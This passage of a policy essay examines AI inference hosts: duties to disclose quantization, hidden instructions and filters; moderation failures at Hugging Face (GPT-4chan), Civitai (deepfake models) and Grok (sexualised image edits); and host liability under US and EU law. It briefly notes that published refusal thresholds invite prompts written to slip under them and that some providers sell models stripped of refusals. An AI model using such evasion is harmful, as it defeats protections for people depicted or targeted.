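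Routers without good tests may punish honest hosts along with dishonest ones. In the forum thread *Kimi vendor verifier*, the operator of another router, Glama, claimed to have dropped every third-party host because some were obviously lying about quantization. The operator gave no evidence, but an honest host might welcome an audit to avoid being dropped this way.

### What a duty of faithful serving would require

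A flat ban on changing models would do more harm than good. It would forbid R1 1776 and the cheap four-bit copies that many customers are happy to buy, and it would make hosts liable for tiny numerical differences that nobody would notice. A duty to disclose would let hosts keep making changes while customers decide which ones they want. It should cover how hosts handle data as well as changes that affect answers, since a customer who sends confidential documents may care more about how they are stored than about the model's numerical precision.

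| Change or practice | What the host should disclose | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | Number of bits used for each model | Compare batches of answers with the published weights |
| Template and settings | Template version and default settings | Replay conversations that require tool calls |
| Hidden instructions | The text, or its purpose if the text must stay secret | Compare answers on the subjects it affects |
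| Filters | Subjects covered, with a mark on each blocked answer | Send harmless prompts close to those subjects |
| Further training | A new model name and an account of the training | Compare answers with the original model's |
| Storage and forwarding | How long data is kept and which companies receive it | Plant unique secrets in prompts |

Testing a host requires choosing a reference to compare it with. Moonshot compares hosts' outputs with those of its own service, whereas Gao and her colleagues compared them with outputs from the published weights. The weights are the better standard for an open model, because a developer can change its service at any time and may run unreleased filters on it. Few customers can run the largest models themselves, but a public auditor or a group of hosts could run a reference copy once and publish the answers.

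Auditors should buy access through ordinary accounts and write new prompts for each test. A dishonest host could recognise a published test and send it to a full-precision copy of the model. Routers are well placed to run these checks because they already send traffic to dozens of hosts. But they also earn money from that traffic and can alter requests themselves, so someone else should test the routers.

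A host that fails a test should be questioned before it is penalized, because the failure doesn't show whether the host secretly saved money or installed a faulty template, and the fault may have come from the developer. An unexplained difference that continues after the host has had time to fix it deserves a public warning, and a false statement about precision or storage deserves an immediate penalty. Passing shows only that the auditor found nothing on those prompts. Planting secrets in prompts has the same weakness, because it reveals that a host stored a prompt only if someone uses the secret.

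Safety filters fit well with this duty if they sit outside the model. A host could leave the weights alone, block requests on the subjects it has listed, and mark each refusal as its own so that the customer does not blame the model. Its answers to other requests should still match the reference copy's. The effects of retraining a model to refuse are harder to contain, as Gao's experiment with code suggests, so a host that retrains a model should sell the result as a different model, as Perplexity did.

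Disclosure makes some filters easier to evade. If a host publishes the exact words or scores that trigger a refusal, people will write prompts that stay just below them. It should be enough for the host to publish which subjects it refuses and how often, and to show the details to an auditor in confidence. Customers would have to take the auditor's word for how the filter works, but that is a smaller drawback than having no filter or one nobody knows about.

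The conflict with privacy is harder to settle. A filter can check a prompt without storing it, but some kinds of misuse show up only across many requests, and a host that stores no requests cannot detect them. MiniMax's monitoring failed its customers because it kept data from requests that were supposed to have zero retention. A host that wants to monitor requests over time should say that the endpoint does not offer zero retention. It could still offer zero retention on another endpoint, perhaps only to vetted customers or for less dangerous models.

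## Hugging Face, Civitai and Grok: hosts of models that produce abusive content

A host that is open about its filters still has to decide what to filter and whether to offer some models at all. This decision is hardest when someone built a model to imitate abuse, or when abuse becomes a common use of the model. Hugging Face, the largest general site for sharing AI models, faced it in 2022 over a language model trained on a hateful forum. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, faced it over thousands of models that imitated real people. xAI faced it later, when people used its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of women and children so that they appeared undressed. In all three cases, outsiders complained before the company imposed its main restrictions.

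### GPT-4chan

Yannic Kilcher, a researcher who makes videos about AI, fine-tuned an open-weight language model on posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, whose users often express racist, antisemitic and misogynist views. He then ran bots that posted more than 30,000 of the model's messages on the board within a few days, without telling the board's users. On 3 June 2022 he released a video about the experiment. He also uploaded the model, GPT-4chan, to Hugging Face, where visitors could download it or try it on its page.

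Hugging Face had no content policy for such a case, as Gorwa and Veale (2024) point out in *Moderating model marketplaces*. Its staff worked out a response publicly on the model's discussion page. In *Decision to Post*, a user called KCramer asked why Kilcher had let the model post so much unfiltered text. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, replied that the experiment was "pretty bad and inappropriate" but that the company would keep the model because it could help researchers study what such training data does. His conditions were that Kilcher warn people about the model's problems and that the box for trying it be switched off.

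Hugging Face had stopped running the model but still let people download it. One commenter objected that this dealt with the smaller risk, since anyone who had the file could generate and post messages automatically, as Kilcher had done. Hugging Face rushed out a feature for restricting access to a model, and soon blocked downloads completely. By then people had downloaded GPT-4chan more than 1,400 times, according to The Gradient, and several had posted copies elsewhere.

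Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, argued that no ethics board would have approved an experiment that exposed teenagers to the bots' messages without their consent. She wanted Hugging Face to copy medical research, where people who want sensitive data must register, describe their project and sign an agreement. Kilcher asked his critics to name a concrete harm that was possible with GPT-4chan but not with older, freely available models. Andrey Kurenkov replied in The Gradient that a finished model saved work for anyone who wanted to build a harassment bot, and that a few days without a known victim proved very little.

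Kilcher's question is a good one for a host to ask, because refusing a model achieves little if an equally harmful one is easy to get elsewhere. But Kurenkov was right that convenience matters. He accepted that GPT-4chan could help people who build hate-speech detectors, though Kilcher could have sent it to them on request. He was less impressed by the model's score on a truthfulness test, which Delangue had also cited as a reason to keep it. GPT-4chan scored higher than two better-known models on the multiple-choice questions, but all three did worse than random guessing, so a model could improve its score just by answering more randomly.

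Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* reports that more than 200 people, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, signed a statement condemning Kilcher's deployment of GPT-4chan. Restricted access was probably the best of the options Hugging Face tried. The complete block mostly hurt researchers who respected it, since anyone else could look for a copy.

Hugging Face wrote most of its rules afterwards. Gorwa and Veale recount that its August 2022 policy set standards for comments but left the rules for models to a public consultation. In June 2023 the company applied a single list of restrictions to everything on the site, covering hate speech, harassment and sexual content made without the consent of the people shown.

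It also covered breaches of a model's licence, so Hugging Face could end up enforcing rules written by third parties. In 2023 it removed a model that apparently imitated China's leader, Xi Jinping, singing. It said that the licence of the underlying software banned political activities, and later added that the rightsholder had requested the removal. Gorwa and Veale object that the model could have produced legitimate satire. GitHub, a site for sharing software, had apparently declined to remove similar tools worldwide when Chinese authorities asked it to in 2021.

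### Civitai and the payment companies

Civitai opened in late 2022. Most of the models on it are adapters, small files that let an existing image model generate something specific, such as one person's face. Someone with a good home computer can make one from as few as 20 photographs.

Two research teams used different labels in Civitai's data to count the adapters and other models that imitated real people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 models that their creators had tagged "Celebrity", with 14.9 million downloads between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Some of the people imitated were barely known, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The team also labelled by hand a smaller set of models from Civitai and Hugging Face, and found that 96% of those imitating real people depicted women.

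Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, instead used a "person of interest" flag in the site's data. The flag marked 33,804 adapters, or 15.27% of the total, which they matched to about 16,000 named people. The two counts are close, which makes both more believable. Neither count measures how many sexual images people made, because users can run a downloaded model in private.

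Wagner and Cetinic also report that the share of images on Civitai rated unsafe for work rose from 41% to 80% in two years. The figure covers all images, whether or not they show a real person, and the unsafe ones include those rated PG-13 for things like revealing clothing and violence.

Civitai's rules forbade sexual images of real people on its pages but allowed models that could produce them, as long as the sample images were not sexual. The site also let users offer rewards, called bounties, for new models. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) reports that Civitai displayed a notice on some bounties for a real person's likeness, allowing only non-commercial use and safe-for-work images. The notice included instructions for the person to request removal, but these help only someone who knows the bounty exists.

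The company was stricter about children. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material. Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to produce photorealistic images of minors, but their search relied on names and descriptions. Wagner and Cetinic looked at training captions and found terms for sexualised depictions of children in about 5.6% of the popular models whose captions they could read.

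Civitai also offered inference through a company called OctoML, which generated the images on Amazon's servers. 404 Media found that OctoML executives had said some of these images "could be categorized as child pornography". OctoML could see the problem because it was running the models, but it and Civitai announced new safeguards only after 404 Media's report.

Payment processors eventually forced Civitai to make much larger changes, although at least one of them, Stripe, had profited from the site. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* reported that Stripe processed payments for Civitai while refusing to serve people who work in the adult industry. The changes came in April 2025, when Civitai banned several kinds of sexual content and depictions of self-harm. It also stopped creators from earning money from the likenesses of real people and made that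 content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*.

A month later Civitai banned all models and images of real people. The ban covered private individuals as well as celebrities, and innocent images as well as sexual ones. Its announcement, *Policy Update* (2025), said the change was required to continue talks with specialist payment companies and had to be finished that week. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported that Civitai also cited new laws in the United States and Europe. Tensor.Art, a similar site, temporarily restricted pornographic and celebrity models under similar pressure.

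### Where the deleted models went

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people after the May announcement, but users had already begun organising to archive them. In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that more than 5,000 had reappeared on Hugging Face. The reporter looked up the models on Wagner and Cetinic's list of deletions in an index the archivists had built. The copies had names like "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity would not find them. Hugging Face did not respond to the reporter's questions.

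That is roughly a tenth of the deleted models, though the reporter may have missed others. People who had downloaded a model before the ban could also keep it. The archivists preserved the files but not the easy search, sample pictures and large audience that Civitai had provided. As with Kiwi Farms, losing a convenient host probably deterred casual users more than committed ones, though nobody has measured this.

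More than a year later, some of the deleted models were still easy to get. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) examined 8,318 models listed on an archive site that publishes no content policy, and found that 997 of them had disappeared from Civitai. The archive stored its files mainly on Hugging Face, where the researchers traced many of them to 942 folders uploaded by only 424 accounts. About 80% of the folders had no description or an empty one, which makes abuse hard to spot for a company that relies heavily on user reports. But Hugging Face could remove a lot of material by reviewing those 424 accounts.

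Some of this may not have broken Hugging Face's rules. 404 Media found no rule explicitly forbidding models of real people. Hawkins and colleagues, who read the policy earlier, quoted a ban on content published without the consent of the people represented. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found re-uploaded files that clearly violated the policy. They had explicit names, and some targeted teenage celebrities. If outsiders can't agree on what a rule covers, uploaders can't be expected to follow it, and the company can avoid deciding what it covers.

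### Written rules and what hosts offer

Wang and colleagues compared the published policies of seven sites that host image models. The table shows which kinds of content three of them prohibit or restrict.

| Content | Civitai | Hugging Face | SeaArt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors in sexual contexts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coercive or illegal sexual acts | Yes | No specific rule | Yes |
| Explicit or fetish content | Yes | No specific rule | Yes |
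| Realistic sexual content | No specific rule | No specific rule | Yes |
| Likenesses of real people | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hate, harassment and extremism | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A general rule can cover some of the gaps, as Hugging Face's consent requirement does for some sexual content. All three hosts restrict hateful content and the likenesses of real people, but differ mainly on lawful pornography. A customer who wants to make adult images of invented people can therefore choose a more permissive host, which is how competition between behavioral policies should work. People depicted in deepfakes can't choose the host because they aren't the customers.

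SeaArt has the strictest of the three policies, but Wang and colleagues found 806 models there that advertised restricted content, and SeaArt had copied 749 of them from Civitai. They found 23,947 such models across eight sites. Not all of these are abusive, since the total includes lawful pornography and copyrighted cartoon characters. It also counts copies and versions separately. A language model labelled 935 as imitating real people and 1,105 as showing minors in sexual contexts. The labels were right about 90% of the time in a check of 500 models, so these smaller counts are rough.

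Inference providers also sell access to some of these models. Wang and colleagues matched 3,928 of them by name or identifier to the catalogue of Runware, a company that runs image models for app developers. Runware doesn't publish how often customers use each model. Some providers also sell access to language models that someone has modified to remove their refusals. Such models have lawful uses, including fiction and research on abuse. But ClawFans, a role-playing project that Wang and colleagues examined, combined such a model with a pornographic image model, and one of its characters was described as a 17-year-old girl.

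Hugging Face has had trouble with models it runs as well as with files it stores. In July 2026 the European group AI Forensics tested a small sample of the site's image-editing tools, nine of the most popular. Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that seven of them undressed a woman when given a plain request, and that only 3% of the site's image tools had any moderation. Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the French media regulator and the police service that handles reports of illegal content online.

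These tools run in web pages on Hugging Face, so users don't need a powerful computer or a copy of the model. In 2022 the company switched off the equivalent tool for GPT-4chan within days.

### Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI develops Grok and runs it on X, the social network he also owns. On 29 December 2025, X began letting users alter photographs with a simple request. People used the feature to show women and children in bikinis, undressed or in sexual poses, and Grok published the results on X.

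The New York Times estimated that Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*). The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, estimated that it produced about 3 million sexualised images of all kinds in 11 days. CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok had produced, and used AI to help classify them. The sample contained 12,995 sexualised images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That is 65%, which is equivalent to about 3 million of the 4.6 million images.

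The estimates are closer than the headlines suggest, because CCDH's total includes men and children. CCDH estimated that almost 2 million of the images showed women, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Its figure of 23,000 sexualised images of children is less precise because it rests on roughly 100 images in the sample. Chance alone could move it by about a fifth in either direction, and mistakes in judging age could move it further. CCDH also did not check whether the people shown had consented, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. Some adults may have edited their own pictures, but that would not make the images of children less serious.

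X restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical limits on undressing people on 14 January. The separate Grok app could still undress people in photographs after these changes, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Several countries banned Grok, and xAI blocked the feature in places where it was illegal.

Other companies in the chain had less direct control. An app store could have removed the X and Grok apps, but people could still have used both in a browser. A cloud company that resold Grok could have dropped it, but the feature would have stayed on X, where xAI ran the model itself. These companies' main power was to penalize xAI for its failure. OctoML, by contrast, could have decided on its own to stop generating Civitai's images.

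### How long it took, and who set the rules

| Action | Time since the model or feature appeared | Main source of pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face switches off the box for GPT-4chan | About three days | Researchers |
| Hugging Face blocks GPT-4chan | Less than three weeks | Researchers |
| Civitai bans models of real people | Two and a half years | Payment companies, new laws and press reports |
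| X limits Grok's image editing to paying users | 11 days | Public outcry |
| X adds limits on undressing people | 16 days | Public outcry and regulators |

xAI's delay is the hardest to excuse. GPT-4chan was a new kind of problem in 2022, and Civitai was a small company that depended on its users' uploads. But xAI had built the feature itself, and by the end of 2025 everyone in the industry knew what people would try to do with it. It could also change the service for every user at once, because nobody outside the company and its partners held the model.

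On Civitai, the payment companies in effect set the rules. Their pressure led to a ban on models of real people, which journalists and researchers had not achieved despite documenting the problem for much longer. The ban had benefits, and the Oxford Internet Institute, where Hawkins and his colleagues work, welcomed it as what their study had recommended. But payment companies are not accountable to the people in the pictures or the people who make them, and their wish to avoid bad publicity is a poor guide to harm. The ban removed two models of Vladimir Putin, which people might have used to mock him, along with models of women who had never agreed to appear in pornography. A rule based on consent and sexual use would have protected the women and still allowed satire, though it would have cost more to enforce than removing every model of a real person.

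A host that stayed neutral about how people used its models would have served victims badly. By 2025, sharing sexual images of someone without consent was illegal in Britain and the United States, but neither country had explicitly banned distributing the tools for making them, according to Transformer. A host that removed only what the law banned would have kept the models online and waited for victims to find the images. By then the damage is hard to undo, because other people can easily copy the images.

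Inference providers can do more to prevent abuse than sites that only store files. Wang and colleagues recommend that providers screen models before offering them and run their own safety filters. A provider could also refuse to undress people in uploaded photographs while still allowing adult images of fictional characters. These measures would not stop someone who runs a copied model at home, but the users of Grok and of the tools on Hugging Face relied on computers run by others.

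## Who is liable when a hosted model causes harm

Whether hosts take such precautions depends partly on whether they can be held liable for failing to. Courts traditionally shielded carriers from most liability for the messages they carried, because carriers had a duty to serve all customers. American and European lawmakers have since given similar protection to internet companies that have no such duty. That protection may not cover a company whose own machines generate the message.

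### The carrier's bargain

Someone who passes on another person's libel can be liable for it along with the author. This rule put telegraph companies at risk because their clerks handled the words of every message. In *O'Brien v. Western Union* (1940), a federal appeals court held that the company was liable only if its clerk happened to know that the sender was acting in bad faith. The court reasoned that a company could not send telegrams promptly if its clerks had to investigate each one, and that cautious clerks would turn away lawful messages.

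New York's highest court went further in protecting telephone companies in *Anderson v. New York Telephone Co.* (1974). A customer had used leased equipment to play recorded attacks on another man to anyone who dialled in. The telephone company left the line connected after the victim complained, but the court held that the company had not published the recordings.

In principle, the victim of a libellous telegram or recording could still sue the person who composed it. Nobody composes a hosted model's answer in that way. The user asks a question, and the developer trained the model months earlier. If the host has a carrier's immunity and the developer cannot be sued, the victim can sue only the app's maker, which may have no money. A user who deals directly with the host may have nobody to sue.

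### Cox and its pirates

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) gave internet access providers much the same protection in copyright law. A firm hired by music companies to trace illegal downloads had sent Cox 163,148 notices about its subscribers over about two years. Sony pointed out that Cox had cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement but hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified. Before the case reached the Supreme Court, a jury had ordered Cox to pay $1 billion.

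All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a company is liable for contributing to its customers' infringement only if it intended them to infringe. A copyright owner can prove intent by showing that the company encouraged infringement, or that its service has no substantial lawful use. Knowing that particular customers are infringing is not enough. Thomas relied on a 1984 ruling that Sony could sell its Betamax video recorder even though some buyers would copy programmes illegally. He also noted that the Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement, and he did not want to extend the liability that judges had added.

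In 1998 Congress created a safe harbour that frees internet companies from liability if, among other things, they cut off repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. Sony argued that nobody would need this safe harbour if serving known infringers were already lawful. Thomas answered that a defence against liability doesn't create liability. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who agreed only with the result, thought he had made the safe harbour obsolete. She wrote that his rule would let a provider sell a connection to a customer it knew had been dropped by his last provider for years of piracy.

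Sotomayor was right about the incentive, since Cox now gets almost no legal benefit from warning anyone. But the rule she feared losing also had drawbacks. One internet address can serve a whole household or a coffee shop, so a provider that cut off every address named in a notice would punish many people who had downloaded nothing.

Unlike telegraph companies, Cox can also refuse customers, because federal law has not treated broadband providers as common carriers since the Sixth Circuit's 2025 ruling. It can still avoid liability for what the customers it keeps do.

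The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) predicts that the *Cox* decision will make it harder to sue AI companies over what their users generate. But an inference host is more exposed than Cox was. A separate doctrine, vicarious liability, applies to a company that profits directly from infringement and could have stopped it. Cox avoided this liability because it charged a flat monthly fee whatever its subscribers did. A host that charges per token earns more from every infringing answer, and it can filter its output. A copyright owner might also argue that the host's own machine made the illegal copy. The host would then be the infringer itself, and *Cox* would not apply.

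### Section 230 and text that nobody wrote

For most other claims, American internet companies rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Congress passed it in 1996 to remove a penalty that two earlier rulings had created for services that reviewed their users' posts. In 1991 a federal judge ruled that the online service CompuServe was not liable for an alleged libel because it had not reviewed the material. In 1995 a New York judge treated Prodigy, another online service, as a publisher, largely because it screened posts. One clause of Section 230 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, and another protects services that block objectionable material in good faith.

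The first clause of Section 230 doesn't protect a company that helped create the information, so developers that serve their own chatbots have a weak claim to its protection. According to Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*, Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote the law, agrees that it would not cover AI output. GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI* reports that Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same during a Supreme Court hearing.

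Lower courts have been moving in this direction. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) contrasts two lines of decisions by federal judges in northern California. One judge held that X kept its protection when it used AI to moderate posts. But in March 2026, the court in *Bouck v. Meta* refused Meta protection because its AI tools had allegedly helped write the advertisements at issue. The plaintiffs soon lost anyway because federal securities law overrode their claims, according to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog.

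In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck continue his defamation suit against Google over false statements by its chatbot Bard, including accusations of sexual assault. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that the judge applied ordinary defamation law and left the new questions about AI for later.

A company that merely runs another developer's open-weight model has a better argument. Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims* lists three things that a defendant must show:

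1. It provides or uses an interactive computer service. A host should pass easily.
2. The claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of the information. A claim that the host spread a falsehood does this. A claim that it sold a badly designed service may not.
3. Another "information content provider" supplied the information.

The third requirement is the difficult one. The host can argue that the developer's training and the customer's prompt determined the answer, and that the host contributed only electricity and processors. The victim can reply that the developer supplied only parameters and the customer only a question, and that the false sentence did not exist until the host's machine produced it. The victim's argument fits the wording of the law better, but the law was meant to put liability on whoever was responsible for the content, which favors the host. Courts have not settled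 the question, and a host would be unwise to build a business that depends on winning this argument.

Even a host with a good defence may have to pay for a long lawsuit. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that a company that loses a Section 230 argument early in a case cannot appeal immediately. Cope warns in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026) that this will make cases slower and more expensive for small services as well as large ones. A small inference host might drop a controversial model just to avoid such a lawsuit.

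### California's statutes and the federal drafts

Three California laws passed in 2025 deal with parts of the problem. One of them, AB 316, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. A host that runs a model probably "uses" it, though the law does not mention hosts. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it, so the law does not make them automatically liable.

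AB 621 applies to companies that keep a sexual deepfake service running. If such a company receives evidence of what its customer is doing and does not stop serving that customer within 30 days, the law presumes that the company is taking part. This is almost the reverse of *Cox*, because knowledge of one customer's conduct creates a duty to act. The law could apply to an inference provider as well as a web host or payment company. But because it concerns services devoted to sexual deepfakes, it is much harder to apply to a general image model that people sometimes misuse.

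From January 2027, AB 853 will bar sites that host generative models from knowingly offering systems that don't put the required hidden marks in their output. The marks help people identify AI-generated pictures, sound and video. The rule covers sites that let people download a model's code or weights, so it applies to a site such as Hugging Face but apparently not to a company that only sells access to a model on its own servers, although that company controls the output much more directly.

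Current federal drafts mostly concern developers. A House draft from June 2026 would make developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. For three years, it would override state laws on developing models but not laws on their use or deployment, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). AB 316 and AB 621 would probably survive, at least as they apply to hosts, but part of the watermarking law that AB 853 amended would not.

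*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators are considering a duty of care for developers of the most advanced models. They had published no text by mid-September. Neither proposal, as reported, would impose these duties on a company that only runs other people's models, and neither is close to becoming law. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to speed up two AI safety bills that month.

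An earlier bill by Senator Josh Hawley would have settled the Section 230 question by denying AI companies immunity for content their systems generate. Fortune (2025) reported that Senator Ted Cruz blocked it.

### Conduits, caches and hosts in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) protects three kinds of intermediary from liability for other people's illegal content. Companies that do less with the content can keep this protection more easily.

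| Category | What the company does | How it loses protection | Nearest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mere conduit | Transmits a customer's information | It starts the transmission, chooses the recipient, or selects or changes the information | A sealed router |
| Caching | Keeps temporary copies to speed up delivery | It changes the information, or keeps a copy after learning that the original is gone | A CDN's copy of a model file |
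| Hosting | Stores information at a customer's request | It knows about illegal content and does not act quickly | A site that stores uploaded models |

An inference provider doesn't fit well into any of these categories. Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026) explains that all three concern information a customer supplies, whereas the provider's machine generates the answer. A company that rents out bare processors fits the host category better, because the customer installs the model and stores the results.

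The EU's AI Act leaves the question open. Its preamble states that companies may offer AI systems as intermediary services (European Commission's *Recital 119*), and the Act does not change the Digital Services Act's liability rules (Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 11*). A Munich court has treated Google's AI search summaries as Google's own content and, Techdirt reports, temporarily barred Google from repeating false claims that linked two publishers to scams. Google had designed the product and put it at the top of its own search results, so a company that only runs someone else's model could still argue that its case is different.

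Hosts can also lose protection by taking an active role in the content they host. In a 2011 case about eBay, the EU's Court of Justice held that a marketplace plays such a role if it helps sellers improve or promote their offers, because this gives it knowledge of the offers or control over them. But in 2021 the court ruled that YouTube did not lose protection merely because it automatically indexed and recommended videos. Under the DSA, looking for illegal content voluntarily and in good faith does not by itself end a company's protection either.

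The safe harbour has limits even for passive hosts. In December 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that an online marketplace could not use it to avoid responsibility for misusing personal data in advertisements, according to Wilson Sonsini's *CJEU Rules on Online Marketplaces Liability for User Content Under the GDPR* (2025). A host whose model publishes private facts about a real person might also be unable to use the safe harbour.

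In their Verfassungsblog article, Bassini and Palumbo propose that companies offering generative AI take on the DSA's duties to handle complaints and assess risks, and in return get a host's protection from liability. Their proposal updates the carrier's bargain by replacing the duty to serve with a duty of care.

### When a host becomes a provider

The AI Act defines "provider" more narrowly than discussions of inference providers usually do. The provider of a general-purpose model is the organisation that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the European market under its own name. Its duties include documenting the model and publishing a summary of the training data. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that uploading a model to another company's site does not make that company the provider. A host that serves the model unchanged under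 the developer's name should not count as the provider either.

Changing a model rarely makes a host its provider. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a host becomes the provider only if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Even then, it has to document only the changes. Perplexity's retraining of DeepSeek R1 on 40,000 prompts would almost certainly fall far below the threshold. The threshold is easy to apply but measures the wrong thing, since a little further training can remove a model's refusals. The threshold also comes from guidelines that do not bind the courts.

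Different rules cover high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or some medical devices. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company becomes the provider of such a system if it puts its own name on it, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A company that only supplies a model or service for someone else's high-risk system must sign a written agreement to give the provider the information and technical access it needs. This requirement probably applies to inference hosts.

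An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these obligations to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amendment also bans, from 2 December 2026, the use of AI to make child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It did not delay the rules for general-purpose models, and the Commission has been able to fine providers of those models since August 2026.

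### One wrong answer in two legal systems

Suppose a firm builds a health app on an open-weight model and pays a host to run the model unchanged. A user asks whether she can take a painkiller with her blood thinner. The model wrongly answers yes, and she nearly dies of internal bleeding. She sues the app maker, the host and the model's developer.

In the United States, her best case is against the app maker, which chose to offer medical advice and decided what checks to run. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a similar lawsuit by a man who alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. OpenAI made and served that model, but the health app's user has to divide the blame among three companies.

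The developer would argue that it released a general-purpose model and had no control over what others built with it. She could reply that people obviously ask such models about medicines, so the developer should have tested for dangerous answers or warned app makers about them.

The host would first claim protection under Section 230, but it is unclear whether a court would accept that claim. If it failed, the plaintiff would still have to show that the host was careless. Running a reputable model as released, for a customer whose purpose the host did not know, is probably not careless. American law also generally protects the supplier of a sound component from liability when someone else uses it to build a dangerous product, unless the supplier took a substantial part in designing that product. In California the host could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously,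 but it would not need that defense. The host would probably win, perhaps after paying legal bills for a year or two.

In Europe the host could not count on the DSA's safe harbour, because no customer had provided the answer. That alone would not make the host liable, and the user would still need a legal basis for her claim. She could rely on national negligence law or on the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and doesn't require a victim to prove carelessness. Under the directive, she would have to show that the product was defective and that the defect injured her.

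The app maker would be the manufacturer. The host might be liable too, because under the directive a digital service counts as a component of a product that can't work without it. But if the host ran the model exactly as released, the claimant would have trouble showing that the defect was in the host's service rather than in the model. The developer might not be liable at all, since the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that releases a model to attract paying customers would find it harder to claim that exemption.

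All three would also cite a 2021 Court of Justice ruling. A newspaper had mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, and one reader was hurt. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot that gives dangerous answers looks more like a faulty machine than a newspaper does, because its purpose is to answer, but a court could disagree.

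### The same case with a filter

Suppose the host had added its own filter for dangerous medical answers, and the filter missed this one. In the United States, this should make little difference to whether Section 230 protects the host. Congress wrote the law so that a company would not lose protection by trying to remove harmful material, and the ruling about X extends this to moderation with AI. A filter that only blocks answers adds nothing to the ones it lets through. If the filter had rewritten the answer or added a note that it was safe, the host would have helped to create the content.

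Where Section 230 doesn't apply, the filter could increase the host's liability. Under American negligence law, someone who volunteers to protect others must take reasonable care, particularly if people rely on the protection. If the host had advertised the filter and the app maker had dropped its own checks as a result, the user would have a much stronger claim. The user could also use the filter's logs as evidence that the host knew about earlier dangerous answers.

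In Europe, the user could argue that the filter was defective without having to blame the model, because the filter would be the host's own work. Adding the filter would not make the host a provider of the model under the AI Act, because a filter uses none of the computing power that counts toward the threshold. If the app were a high-risk system, adding the filter after the app had passed its safety assessment might count as a substantial modification. EU officials were still drafting guidance on that term in June 2026, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

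### Looking away or taking care

In both legal systems, a host has the simplest defence if it adds no filter, keeps no logs and asks customers no questions. Taking care can still save it money if that prevents enough injuries. In an invented example, a host without a filter causes 100 injuries a year and has to pay for 1% of them, or one a year. With a filter, it might have to pay for 5% of the remaining injuries because it had promised protection. If the filter prevented 90 injuries, the host would pay for one every two years, but if it prevented only 50, the host would pay for five every two years, more than without a filter. At these rates, a host would lose money by adding any filter that prevented less than 80% of injuries.

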